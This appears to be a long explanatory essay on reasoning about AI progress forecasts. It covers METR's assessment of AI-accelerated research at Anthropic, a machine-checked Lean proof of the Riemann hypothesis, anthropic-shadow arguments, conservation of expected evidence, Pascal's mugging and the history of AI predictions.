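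Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with its Mythos model and then returned to its old pace. Including unreleased models makes that harder to argue and raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Companies choose which models to release, so the public record is a selected sample.

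All these figures concern well-specified tasks. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic saw "signs of life".

### Updating on a verdict without its grounds

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what Anthropic had removed.

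Anthropic's motives are hard to read. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public and so had a reason to appear to be racing ahead. But in August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A company that wanted to boast would have rounded 1.97 up to two. Anthropic also had a possible reason to round down, because its safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

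METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its AI. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. In May, however, METR (2026) had said publicly that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion and that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". An evaluator afraid of offending the company would hardly have done that. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the result.

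Suppose a reader gives a prior of 10% to the claim that AI has made Anthropic's progress at least one and a half times as fast. All the probabilities in this example are invented. If the claim is true, there is a 70% chance that METR would publish a verdict like this one. If it is false, there is a 15% chance that METR would publish it anyway: 10% because it misread ambiguous data, 3% because of what Anthropic chose to show, and 2% because of somebody's motives. The verdict therefore has a Bayes factor of 70/15, or about 4.7, and raises the reader's probability from 10% to 34%.

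Suppose that METR had published everything and outside experts had found no mistake. A false verdict would have been much less likely to survive, so the 15% might fall to 4%. The Bayes factor would then be 17.5, and the reader's probability would be 66%. The redactions therefore matter a lot, because they make it harder for outside experts to catch errors.

The redactions themselves are hardly evidence for or against the acceleration. If the acceleration is real, Anthropic has methods worth hiding from competitors, which is roughly the reason it gave, but it might also hide trade secrets or unimpressive-looking data if there were no acceleration. METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so it may be less spectacular than some readers will assume.

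Readers also shouldn't count the AECI figures as additional support for METR's verdict, because METR used them to reach it. Anyone who relies entirely on METR should be no more confident than METR is, and should remember the figures 1.3 and 3 along with "twice as fast".

### From a doubling to a tenfold speed-up

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra now works at METR, but she did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

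Cotra first points out that AI models improve both because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling of capability a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and computing power still contributes one, better methods must contribute three, so researchers must be finding improvements three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

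Finding better methods takes experiments as well as labour. In the simple model she uses, in which the two matter about equally,

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If the computing power for experiments stays on its old path, doubling research output takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of perhaps ten times, which she compares to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. She calls this estimate very uncertain.

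The reasoning is sound within limits, but it magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast, the same illustration gives a labour speed-up of about 2.6 before allowing for diminishing returns, and if progress is three times as fast, it gives 25. The result also depends on the computing power available for experiments, which Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, considers a likely cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, not for experiments. If researchers had twice as much computing power for experiments as the old trend implied, they would need only half the labour speed-up.

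Cotra notes that her result fits informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's staff voted with emoji. On average, they said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. But her inference could have produced anything from about 3 to 25, so it would have matched many possible poll results. METR itself treated the polls as very loose evidence.

Such answers may also be too high. In METR's May survey (2026), people who used AI tools reported a median speed-up of 3 times, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Speed can rise more than value because someone may finish ten experiments in the time one used to take, even if none of them was worth doing. So an average answer of 12 would not be very surprising even if researchers were only three or four times as productive.

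Records of code are less subjective, but they also need interpretation. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, concludes that AI coding tools alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

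In April, when Anthropic's figure was 4, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argued that a real fourfold speed-up was very unlikely. In the rest of the title, the author says they would "radically shorten" their timelines if it were true. This is a good way to treat doubtful evidence because it separates whether the number is right from what would follow if it were, and lets others check later whether the author followed through.

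### When the result surprises the forecaster's own model

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's assessment to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, their computer model of AI progress had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive.

A forecaster faced with unusual evidence can conclude that something unlikely has happened, that the model was wrong, or that the new data are wrong. If something unlikely has happened but the model is sound, the forecaster can keep the model and update it with the new fact. If the model was wrong, its other forecasts are also in doubt. If the data are wrong, little should change.

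Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each of these explanations. Suppose a forecaster starts out 80% sure that a model is sound. The model gives a large speed-up a 4% chance, and the forecaster would give it a 25% chance if the model were unsound. An evaluator then reports a large speed-up. If the speed-up was real, the evaluator had a 70% chance of reporting it. The table compares the results for an evaluator with a 10% chance of reporting a large speed-up when there was none and an evaluator with a 2% chance.

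| Explanation | Before the report | After it, with 10% false reports | After it, with 2% false reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speed-up, sound model | 3% | 15% | 30% |
| Real speed-up, unsound model | 5% | 23% | 46% |
| No speed-up, sound model | 77% | 51% | 20% |
| No speed-up, unsound model | 15% | 10% | 4% |

With the less reliable evaluator, the most likely explanation is still that the report is false. With the more reliable one, the speed-up is probably real, and the chance that the model is unsound rises from 20% to 50%. Surprising data should therefore lower our confidence in a model only to the extent that we trust the data.

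Lifland and colleagues mostly trusted METR. They kept their old model but discarded every simulated future that did not match the 1.7-fold speed-up, and they tried simpler methods too. Each method gives a date for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

| Method | Forecast date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | mid-2028 |
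| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Keep only the old model's futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

Using these results, they settled on 2027 as the likely year. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

The February date deserves the least trust. If a model gives an event a probability below 4%, fewer than 40 of every 1,000 simulated futures will match it, and those futures have the most unusual settings. In the typical matching future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. People could check this, and it is somewhat at odds with METR's finding that AI could not yet contribute much on its own to the most important parts of training. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026,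 which ruled out some of the fastest-growing futures, the forecast moved later. They looked for the reason their model had failed but reached no strong conclusions.

Lifland and Kokotajlo's own earlier assessment, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in *AI 2027*. By July their preliminary figure was 75%. Yet if METR is right, AI is now speeding up research five months ahead of that scenario. The scenario's model may underestimate how much AI of a given ability helps researchers, METR's estimate may be too high, or both.

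Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result and thinks anyone who was must have made a mistake earlier. He points out that six weeks before, in a document published with its model Opus 5.5, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. That is a fair criticism of forecasters who ignored the companies' own statements, but events with a 4% chance do happen one time in 25, so one surprise is not enough to show that a forecaster reasoned badly.

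Tadepalli doubts the forecast for a different reason. METR's evidence is about automating AI research, but AI that beats experts at nearly everything may also need data from other fields, which could take much longer to collect. Suppose the Superhuman AI Researcher has a 70% chance of arriving in 2027. If the broader AI then has a 50% chance of following by the end of the year, its overall probability is 35%, but if that chance is only 10%, the probability falls to 7%. METR's assessment doesn't favor either figure, because its Bayes factor for the step from the researcher to the broader AI is about 1.

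### A proof that nobody has read

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the points at which the zeta function equals zero. These points are closely connected with how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with the company's AI, Claude. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

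A small program called a *kernel* checks whether every step of a Lean proof follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. It applies the same test to every line, whoever wrote the proof. An equally long argument in English would be almost worthless as evidence, because it could contain a mistake that no referee would find.

But a kernel cannot check whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Eight days before the proof came out, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard published four questions to ask about any AI-written proof in Lean. Members of the Lean community and of the one behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, used these questions to test the proof and published their answers in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

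| Question | What could be wrong | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement correct? | It might say something easier than the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had carefully vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Parts might be missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | A theorem might have the right name but different content | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement |
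| Is the proof valid? | The checker might have a bug, or the code might interfere with it | Several checkers in different programming languages tested an inert copy of the proof |

Human judgment matters most for the formal statement. The Mathlib version, only a couple of lines long, is that if the zeta function is zero at a point *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of *s* is ½. The statement excludes 1 because the zeta function has no proper value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Alpöge could not have adjusted this statement to suit his proof, because it was already in Mathlib, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* had described it in 2025.

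The release also proves the corresponding hypothesis for a wider family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, and readers had more to check there. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that the release contains its own statements of those theorems. In two of them, a "greater than" sign excludes points where the functions are zero, and the statements would be false if the sign were "greater than or equal to".

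Code that compiled had misled people about the Riemann hypothesis before. In a discussion in the *Zulip Chat Archive*, someone who had written an earlier "formalization" admitted misunderstanding how Lean handles restrictions on where a function applies, then announced a rebuilt version. It compiled cleanly and contained no placeholders, but the hypothesis remained open.

Another trick would be to add the desired result as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He also recorded results that a hostile reader could have called failures. Two older checkers stopped without a verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof, and a newer version of one of them accepted the proof. Another checker reached its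 step limit on 5 of the 175,187 files and accepted them once he raised the limit.

Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is consistent. Sutherland also records that nanoda, a kernel written independently in the programming language Rust, accepted the whole exported proof. The proof could be wrong only if independently written programs all made a mistake on the same file, which is so improbable that the checks settle the matter. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out that nobody yet understood the proof, but we can know that a theorem is true before we understand why.

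Readers of METR's assessment could easily follow the evidence, but they are not allowed to see it. By contrast, although nobody could read the whole Lean proof, anyone with a large enough computer could check it, so trusting the proof does not require trusting Anthropic. Sutherland's fastest check took under four minutes.

The kernel does not check how much of the work Claude did. The evidence for that is Alpöge's account, which is ordinary testimony from an employee of the company, and the form of the proof. A person writing 500 lines of Lean a day would need 93 years to write the proof's 17 million. Ordinary software can also produce code in bulk, but mathematicians had access to such software for decades without proving the hypothesis. A proof of this kind would be very surprising if AI had contributed little.

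### The disasters that nobody could remember

If a technology had destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to notice, so the historical record could not have included it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the part of history that we could not have observed for this reason the *anthropic shadow*, and argued that the record makes us underestimate the risk of such disasters. This is one reply to people who take comfort in the fact that no technology has destroyed humanity so far.

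Max Tegmark and Bostrom made a similar argument in 2005. They wrote that if intelligent life needs at least 4.6 billion years to appear, the Earth's survival cannot rule out that a typical place in the universe loses all its life every thousand years, because any observers would be on the lucky planets that survived.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the shadow makes essentially no difference to our estimates. To see why, imagine 1,000 dangerous planets, each with a 50% chance of a potentially fatal disaster in a given century, and 1,000 safer ones, each with a 10% chance. On both kinds of planet, such a disaster kills everybody half the time.

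| After one century | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
|---|---|---|
| No disaster | 500 | 900 |
| Disaster, with survivors | 250 | 50 |
| Disaster, no survivors | 250 | 50 |

If your planet has had no disaster, the Bayes factor in favour of its being one of the safer planets is 900/500, or 1.8. It would be the same if disasters always left survivors, because the first row would not change.

The shadow makes a dangerous planet's history look too quiet, but survival is evidence of safety, and the two effects cancel out. Someone worried about the shadow would compare only the planets that still have people. Among these, 95% of the safer planets and 67% of the dangerous ones have had no disaster, which gives a Bayes factor of only 1.42. But 950 in 1,000 safer planets have survivors, against 750 in 1,000 dangerous ones, so the fact that you are alive adds a Bayes factor of 1.27. Multiplying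 the two factors gives 1.8 again.

The same is true of narrow escapes. The survivors of a disaster should favour the dangerous kind of planet by 250 to 50, or five to one. The ratio would be the same if everyone always survived, with 500 and 100 in place of 250 and 50.

Thomas's argument treats one's own survival as evidence, which can seem odd because nobody could have observed the alternative. The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad makes it seem more natural. A prisoner who is still alive after fifty marksmen have fired should suspect that they meant to miss, even though only a living prisoner could wonder about it. But not everybody reasons this way about whole populations. People who follow the self-sampling assumption, which MacAskill used to argue that our century is probably not special, compare themselves only with people who exist. If they also think there are many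 planets like ours, all equally dangerous or all equally safe, they may stop at 1.42.

If Thomas is right, we can take the record of past technologies at face value, but its weight as evidence depends on how many of them were comparable with AI. Suppose we are unsure whether a comparable technology has a 1% or a 20% chance of destroying us. Surviving ten of them would favour the lower figure by a factor of 0.99¹⁰/0.8¹⁰, or about 8. Surviving two, perhaps nuclear weapons and engineered germs, would favour it by only about 1.5. Someone who fears AI because it could pursue aims of its own can say that no earlier technology was comparable, in which case the record has a Bayes factor of 1 and favours neither figure.

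## What should you do with an argument you cannot fault but do not believe?

Someone can read the case for transformative AI, find nothing wrong with it, and go on planning a career and a pension as if it were false. A Moorean argument would justify this only if the person knew the conclusion was false, and nobody knows that about the world of 2050. So either the person has missed a flaw in the argument, or they have not adjusted their expectations to fit the evidence.

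### Convinced but not worried

In 2023, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy, described this gap in his own thinking about the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims. For years he had thought the argument for this risk was strong enough to take seriously, but he didn't feel worried. He could picture cities burnt in a nuclear war, but when he looked at farmland from a bus, he couldn't picture what AI was supposed to do to it. He took his lack of fear as a sign that something might be wrong with the argument.

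Carlsmith still thinks such feelings can be useful, and that people who tell you to ignore them may be trying to get around your defences. But he trusts them less than he did, because he kept feeling surprised by things he had expected. When a friend said in 2022 that intelligent agents would soon be living in simulations, he agreed. The next April he read that researchers had put 25 AI characters into a world much like the computer game The Sims, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He suddenly felt it was more plausible that we live in a simulation, although he would have predicted such an experiment if anyone had asked.

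He found a similar mistake in his numbers. In 2021 he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that somebody would build the kind of AI that could cause one at 65%. Dividing 5 by 65 gives a little under 8%, so his numbers implied that once such machines existed, he would be about 92% sure that things would turn out well. When he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of catastrophe.

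### Today's probability is an average

Carlsmith relies on a rule that Yudkowsky states in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007): the probability you give a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities you expect to give it later, weighted by how likely each is. If H is the claim and E is some evidence that may or may not turn up, then

P(H) = P(H|E) × P(E) + P(H|not E) × P(not E).

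Suppose a woman gives transformative AI by 2040 a probability of 10%. She also thinks there is a 60% chance that within two years AI will carry out a whole research project well, and that seeing this would raise her estimate to 50%. Even if her estimate would otherwise fall to zero, the average of her possible future estimates is 60% × 50%, or 30%. If it would otherwise fall only to 5%, the average is 32%, so in both cases 10% is too low by her own account.

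She does not have to move to 30%, because the rule shows only that her numbers conflict. She could decide that the research project has at most a 20% chance of happening, or that it should bring her estimate to no more than about 17%. But she has to change at least one of her numbers now, without waiting for the evidence.

The rule also limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. The chance that evidence will ever double your probability is at most 1 in 2, and the chance that it will multiply it by ten is at most 1 in 10. Carlsmith applies this to Thorstad, who had put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at one in five million. Someone who means that figure literally must be at least 99.998% sure of never seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%. (Thorstad has since called the figure too generous and doubts that such estimates make sense.) Similarly, someone who is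 99.99% sure of catastrophe must think there is at most a 1% chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99%.

All this assumes that your later self will respond sensibly to evidence. A man with a fear of flying knows that he will think a crash much more likely once he is on the plane, but that gives him no reason to think so now. The people around you can have the same effect. Dorst (2023) points out in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* that people's beliefs often shift predictably as they sort themselves into like-minded groups. A student about to join an AI company may foresee that she will soon share her colleagues' views. This gives her a reason to change her mind now only if she expects them to convince her with good evidence.

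The rule is also no reason to stick to an old number. If you said 0.1% last year and now see that you hadn't thought it through, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving straight to the better estimate.

### Changes of mind you can see coming

A good reasoner can sometimes predict the direction of her next change of mind, as long as the changes she expects, weighted by their probability, average out to zero. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe every year for the next 24 years, and none after that. Your estimate of the total risk is then 21.4%. There is a 99% chance that the coming year will be safe and you will lower your estimate to 20.6%, and a 1% chance that it will jump to 100%. You should therefore expect a long run of small reductions, balanced by a small chance of a very large increase.

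Carlsmith describes an AI sceptic who should expect to become more worried, using an example from the researcher Katja Grace. You are in a boat, and there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is none, a sign after one mile will tell you so. A waterfall has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is now 8%. You have an 80% chance of passing the one-mile point without seeing a sign, which would raise your risk to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks that AGI is likely but probably harmless should become somewhat more worried as AGI gets closer. But the example doesn't justify a jump from 8% to 50% when no sign appears.

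Carlsmith also suggested that evidence should usually move people towards the truth, and a commenter objected with two examples. If you don't know where on a river the waterfall is, every mile without one makes you less afraid, even if the waterfall is at the end. And if you are forecasting where a random walk will finish, about half of its steps will move your forecast further from the answer. So being consistent doesn't guarantee that you are getting closer to the truth.

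Frequent reversals are more suspicious than a steady drift. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, prove that a Bayesian's beliefs move, on average, only as much as her uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in her probability *p*, and uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). At 20%, her uncertainty is 0.16. Each trip from 20% to 30% and back adds 0.02 of movement but leaves her uncertainty unchanged. After eight such trips, she has moved as much as she should, on average, by the time she learns the answer for certain. A single reversal is no sign of a problem. Kokotajlo and Lifland made one, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, when they moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026.

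### When it is wise to resist a good argument

The discussion so far favours argument over intuition. Alexander makes the opposite case in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young he read *Ages in Chaos*, in which Immanuel Velikovsky rewrote ancient history, and it seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. He stopped switching sides after he read other cranks. Several of them argued almost as well as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. For example, one traced the story of Noah's flood to the sinking of Atlantis, and another to a shift in the Earth's orbit. Alexander concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in this field, and decided to believe the professors of archaeology.

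This is sound Bayesian reasoning. If nine out of ten false theories of ancient history would have convinced him, then being convinced by a theory has a Bayes factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, so he should more or less keep his prior. But he goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that such a theory is right, because keeping his prior doesn't mean lowering it to zero.

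Alexander thinks most people are right to resist arguments for strange conclusions most of the time, because otherwise any politician or swindler could talk them into anything. He notes that a surprising number of terrorists are engineers, and suggests that clever people who have never been fooled by an argument may not have learned to distrust one. Good doctors ignore exciting new studies until others have confirmed them, since by some estimates more than half of medical studies are wrong. But he admits that only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something everybody believes is false.

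A reader without training in economics may be convinced by the case for explosive growth, and then by the case for bottlenecks. That reader should fall back on a prior, which need not be close to zero. Deferring to experts supports common sense about Velikovsky, but it doesn't do so for AI. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% chance to human extinction or something similarly bad. Learned helplessness is also a response to arguments, and much of the evidence about AI comes from observing what it does. Someone who can't judge a theory of growth can still see whether an AI system has done the work she gave it.

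### Rules that fail only when it matters

Alexander later warned against the opposite habit in *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (2022), on his blog Astral Codex Ten. His first example is a pillow shop guard who stops checking noises because they kept turning out to be the wind. The guard is right 99.9% of the time, but the shop could replace him with a rock that has "there are no robbers" written on it. A futurist who answers every prediction of upheaval with "nothing ever changes" has the same problem.

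Alexander also imagines an island with a volcano that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of the queen's advisers study the lava and occasionally raise a false alarm. Others secretly follow a rule of always saying the volcano is not erupting. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the advisers who are always right, so after 500 years nobody is studying the lava. The chance of at least one eruption in that time is about 39%.

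Experts who apply a rule of thumb instead of examining the case create false confidence. Suppose you are 99.9% sure that a new technology won't change everything. Several experts say they have studied it and agree, so you become 99.999% sure. If they merely applied the rule you were already using, they would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, and you should have stayed at 99.9%. A long record of correct dismissals is therefore weak evidence that a sceptic would notice an exception. Variation in the sceptic's confidence from case to case is more informative, because someone who examines each case will sometimes worry over nothing.

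Mowshowitz replies in *Rock is Strong* that the futurist would lose any contest with proper scoring, because one real upheaval would ruin his score. Whether it would depends on the scoring method. Suppose one of 100 predicted upheavals happens, and the futurist gives each a chance of one in a million while a rival gives each 1%. The Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, hardly separates them, at 0.0100 for the futurist and 0.0099 for the rival. But a logarithmic score would reflect that the rival gave the actual pattern of events about 3,700 times as much probability. Mowshowitz still thinks a good forecaster might keep the rock on the desk as a reminder not to get overexcited.

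### Reasonable resistance or evasion?

In 1631 the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of women condemned as witches, described how their judges reasoned. The judges took a wicked life as proof of guilt, and a good life as proof too, because they believed witches pretend to be virtuous. But a wicked life and a good life can't both be evidence of guilt, because if an observation would make a claim more likely, its absence must make the claim less likely.

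The best protection against reasoning like the judges' is to write down in advance what would change your mind, and by how much. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being under 15 and a 20% chance of it being over 40. By early March an AI system had reached an estimated 12 hours, and she said her forecast looked much too low. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, but because she had published a range, neither she nor her readers could pretend she had expected this. Sceptics who rely on expert reviewers' rejection of AI-written research papers could likewise say now what they will believe if reviewers accept such papers next year.

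Sceptics often say that they will take AI risk seriously once it is academically respectable. Carlsmith asks them how likely that is. If there is a 10% chance that a leading journal will publish a strong case within ten years, and this would raise a sceptic's estimate of the risk to 1%, that estimate should already be at least 0.1%. He is equally critical of a worried person he once overheard, who would accept observations as reasons to worry more but only theoretical arguments as reasons to worry less.

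Another test is whether an equally good argument would support the opposite conclusion, or one that is plainly false. The philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi calls it baseless to claim that AI will probably be smarter than us by 2030. She argues that nobody can say exactly what a machine would have to do to build one smarter than us, or they would have built it already. Häggström (2026), in *Against radical skepticism about future technologies*, answers that this argument proves too much, because people could have said the same about any invention before somebody made it. The argument therefore can't help us tell which inventions are coming. He is right that a forecast can have a basis even if nobody yet knows how to build the machine, especially as developers already train AI systems whose inner workings they could not have written out. But not knowing how to build it is a reason to be unsure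 about dates, and Hattiangadi was objecting to a forecast for only a few years away.

It also matters whether the person who made the argument could have reached a different conclusion. Someone who starts with the conclusion can try different premises until the argument looks sound, and could probably do this even if the conclusion were false. Davidson, by contrast, chose a method that could have given very different answers, and in his work on growth he took a slowdown as seriously as an explosion. An argument's origin matters a lot when you have to trust the author's choice of premises, though not when you can check every step, as with a proof in Lean.

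Sceptics can apply this test to themselves. Suppose a man doubted forecasts of AI mainly because he thought it would never prove an important theorem. After Alpöge used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, he says that mathematics was never the point and that he is as doubtful as before. He may be right to go on doubting, but if the proof did not reduce his doubt at all, then his doubt never rested on whether AI could prove such a theorem.

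### Acting on a forecast you do not believe

You can act on a forecast without believing it. If a precaution costs $1,000 and would save you $20,000 if the forecast came true, it is worth taking if the probability is above 5%. Someone who gives the forecast 10% expects it to be wrong and should still take the precaution. But someone who gives it 60% should not stop saving for old age, because there is a 40% chance of needing the money. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives somewhat less than even odds that AI able to fully automate AI research will arrive in 2027. He concludes that a plan is bad if it depends on having more time than that, or if it fails when AI takes longer.

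Waiting for certainty is also a decision. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50% and expects the answers to come too late. If he is right about the timing, people will have to decide on precautions while they still disagree about the risk.

But if a small probability can justify action, large stakes can seem to make up for missing evidence. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, and promises to use magic the next day to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion that the man has such powers and will keep his word. That makes the promise worth 100 happy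 days on average, while the wallet is worth only one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal resisted an offer of money. He thought there might be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would pay him back ten times the contents of his wallet, but a much smaller chance of 2,000 times, because the man probably didn't have that much. When the mugger offered magic instead, Pascal settled on a probability before he heard the size of the promise, so the mugger could name a large enough number. The promise is no evidence that the mugger can keep it, since anyone can say "1,000 quadrillion" as easily as "ten".

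Hanson proposed a "leverage penalty", which makes a claim less probable the more people it would put in one person's power. MacAskill's low prior for being among the most influential people ever works similarly. But Yudkowsky objected that such a penalty might make us reject claims that are probable enough to act on (Wikipedia, *Pascal's mugging*). Another reply is that Pascal might just as easily gain a vast reward by keeping his wallet, perhaps from another magician who rewards prudence, so the tiny chances cancel out. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own calculations of what a choice is worth.

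Concern about AI involves far larger probabilities than a Pascal's mugging, although critics sometimes call it one. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% a reasonable number for the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within 20 years. That may be far too high, but people can dispute it with evidence. One person's chance of preventing such a disaster is much smaller. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares this to voting, which many people think worthwhile although a single vote almost never decides an election.

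The comparison with a mugging is fairer when someone combines a tiny probability with an enormous future. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) imagines a mugger in a pub who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future, rather than magic, and a minute chance that buying him a pint will affect it. Thorstad's one in five million shows how this can happen with AI. Multiplied by the 8.3 billion people alive today, it gives about 1,700 expected deaths, enough to justify some spending on safety. Counting a hundred trillion future people as well raises the total to 20 million, and counting a trillion trillion would justify almost any sacrifice. The total grows without our learning anything more about AI. Someone who accepts Hinton's 10% doesn't need to count future generations to justify precautions, because the expected deaths among people alive today already come to 830 million.

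## How have ordinary and surprising forecasts of AI fared?

How much you should trust your disbelief in a forecast depends partly on how often such disbelief has been right. For most of the roughly seventy years that people have been forecasting AI, those who expected little were more accurate than the enthusiasts. Since about 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how capable AI systems would become, though people who expected the economy to carry on much as before have been right so far.

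### The optimism of the founders

Muehlhauser (2016) studied the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, tracing many to their original sources, and found that hype peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1959 I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, give or take a factor of one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he put the date at 1978, and in 1970 he moved it to 1994, give or take ten years.

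These men had reasons for their optimism. Some early researchers wrongly believed that anyone who understood great chess would understand the core of human intelligence, and most mistakenly expected to find out how people think in only a few years.

But some of the best-known examples of hype are misleading. People often quote Simon's 1960 claim that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". In the same passage, he expected people to keep their advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so he may not have been describing a machine that could replace everybody. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as expecting a machine with the intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the journalist said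 that many of the article's quotations were made up or out of context. The article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong. Minsky later said he had believed at the time that it would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of him saying so before 1981.

A 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists is better evidence than any of these quotations. Asked when machines would have the intelligence of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50 years. No such machine existed by 2022, so nearly six in ten had been too optimistic. But the most common answer was right, so excessive optimism was far from universal in the field.

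In the AI boom of the 1980s, companies bought *expert systems*, programs that imitated the decisions of specialists in one narrow field. One helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that its promoters were mostly promising useful products of this kind. A search for published forecasts of human-level AI found only three from 1971 to 1992. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of the excitement, to warn their colleagues that exaggerated hopes would end in disappointment.

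Karnofsky concludes that this history gives little reason to impose a massive burden of proof on careful forecasts today. He is right that one period of excessive optimism, among a small group of researchers, is not a long series of failures. But that period does show that the people who build AI can misjudge by decades how much work remains, and such people are again making many of the boldest forecasts.

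### Good and bad reasons for doubt

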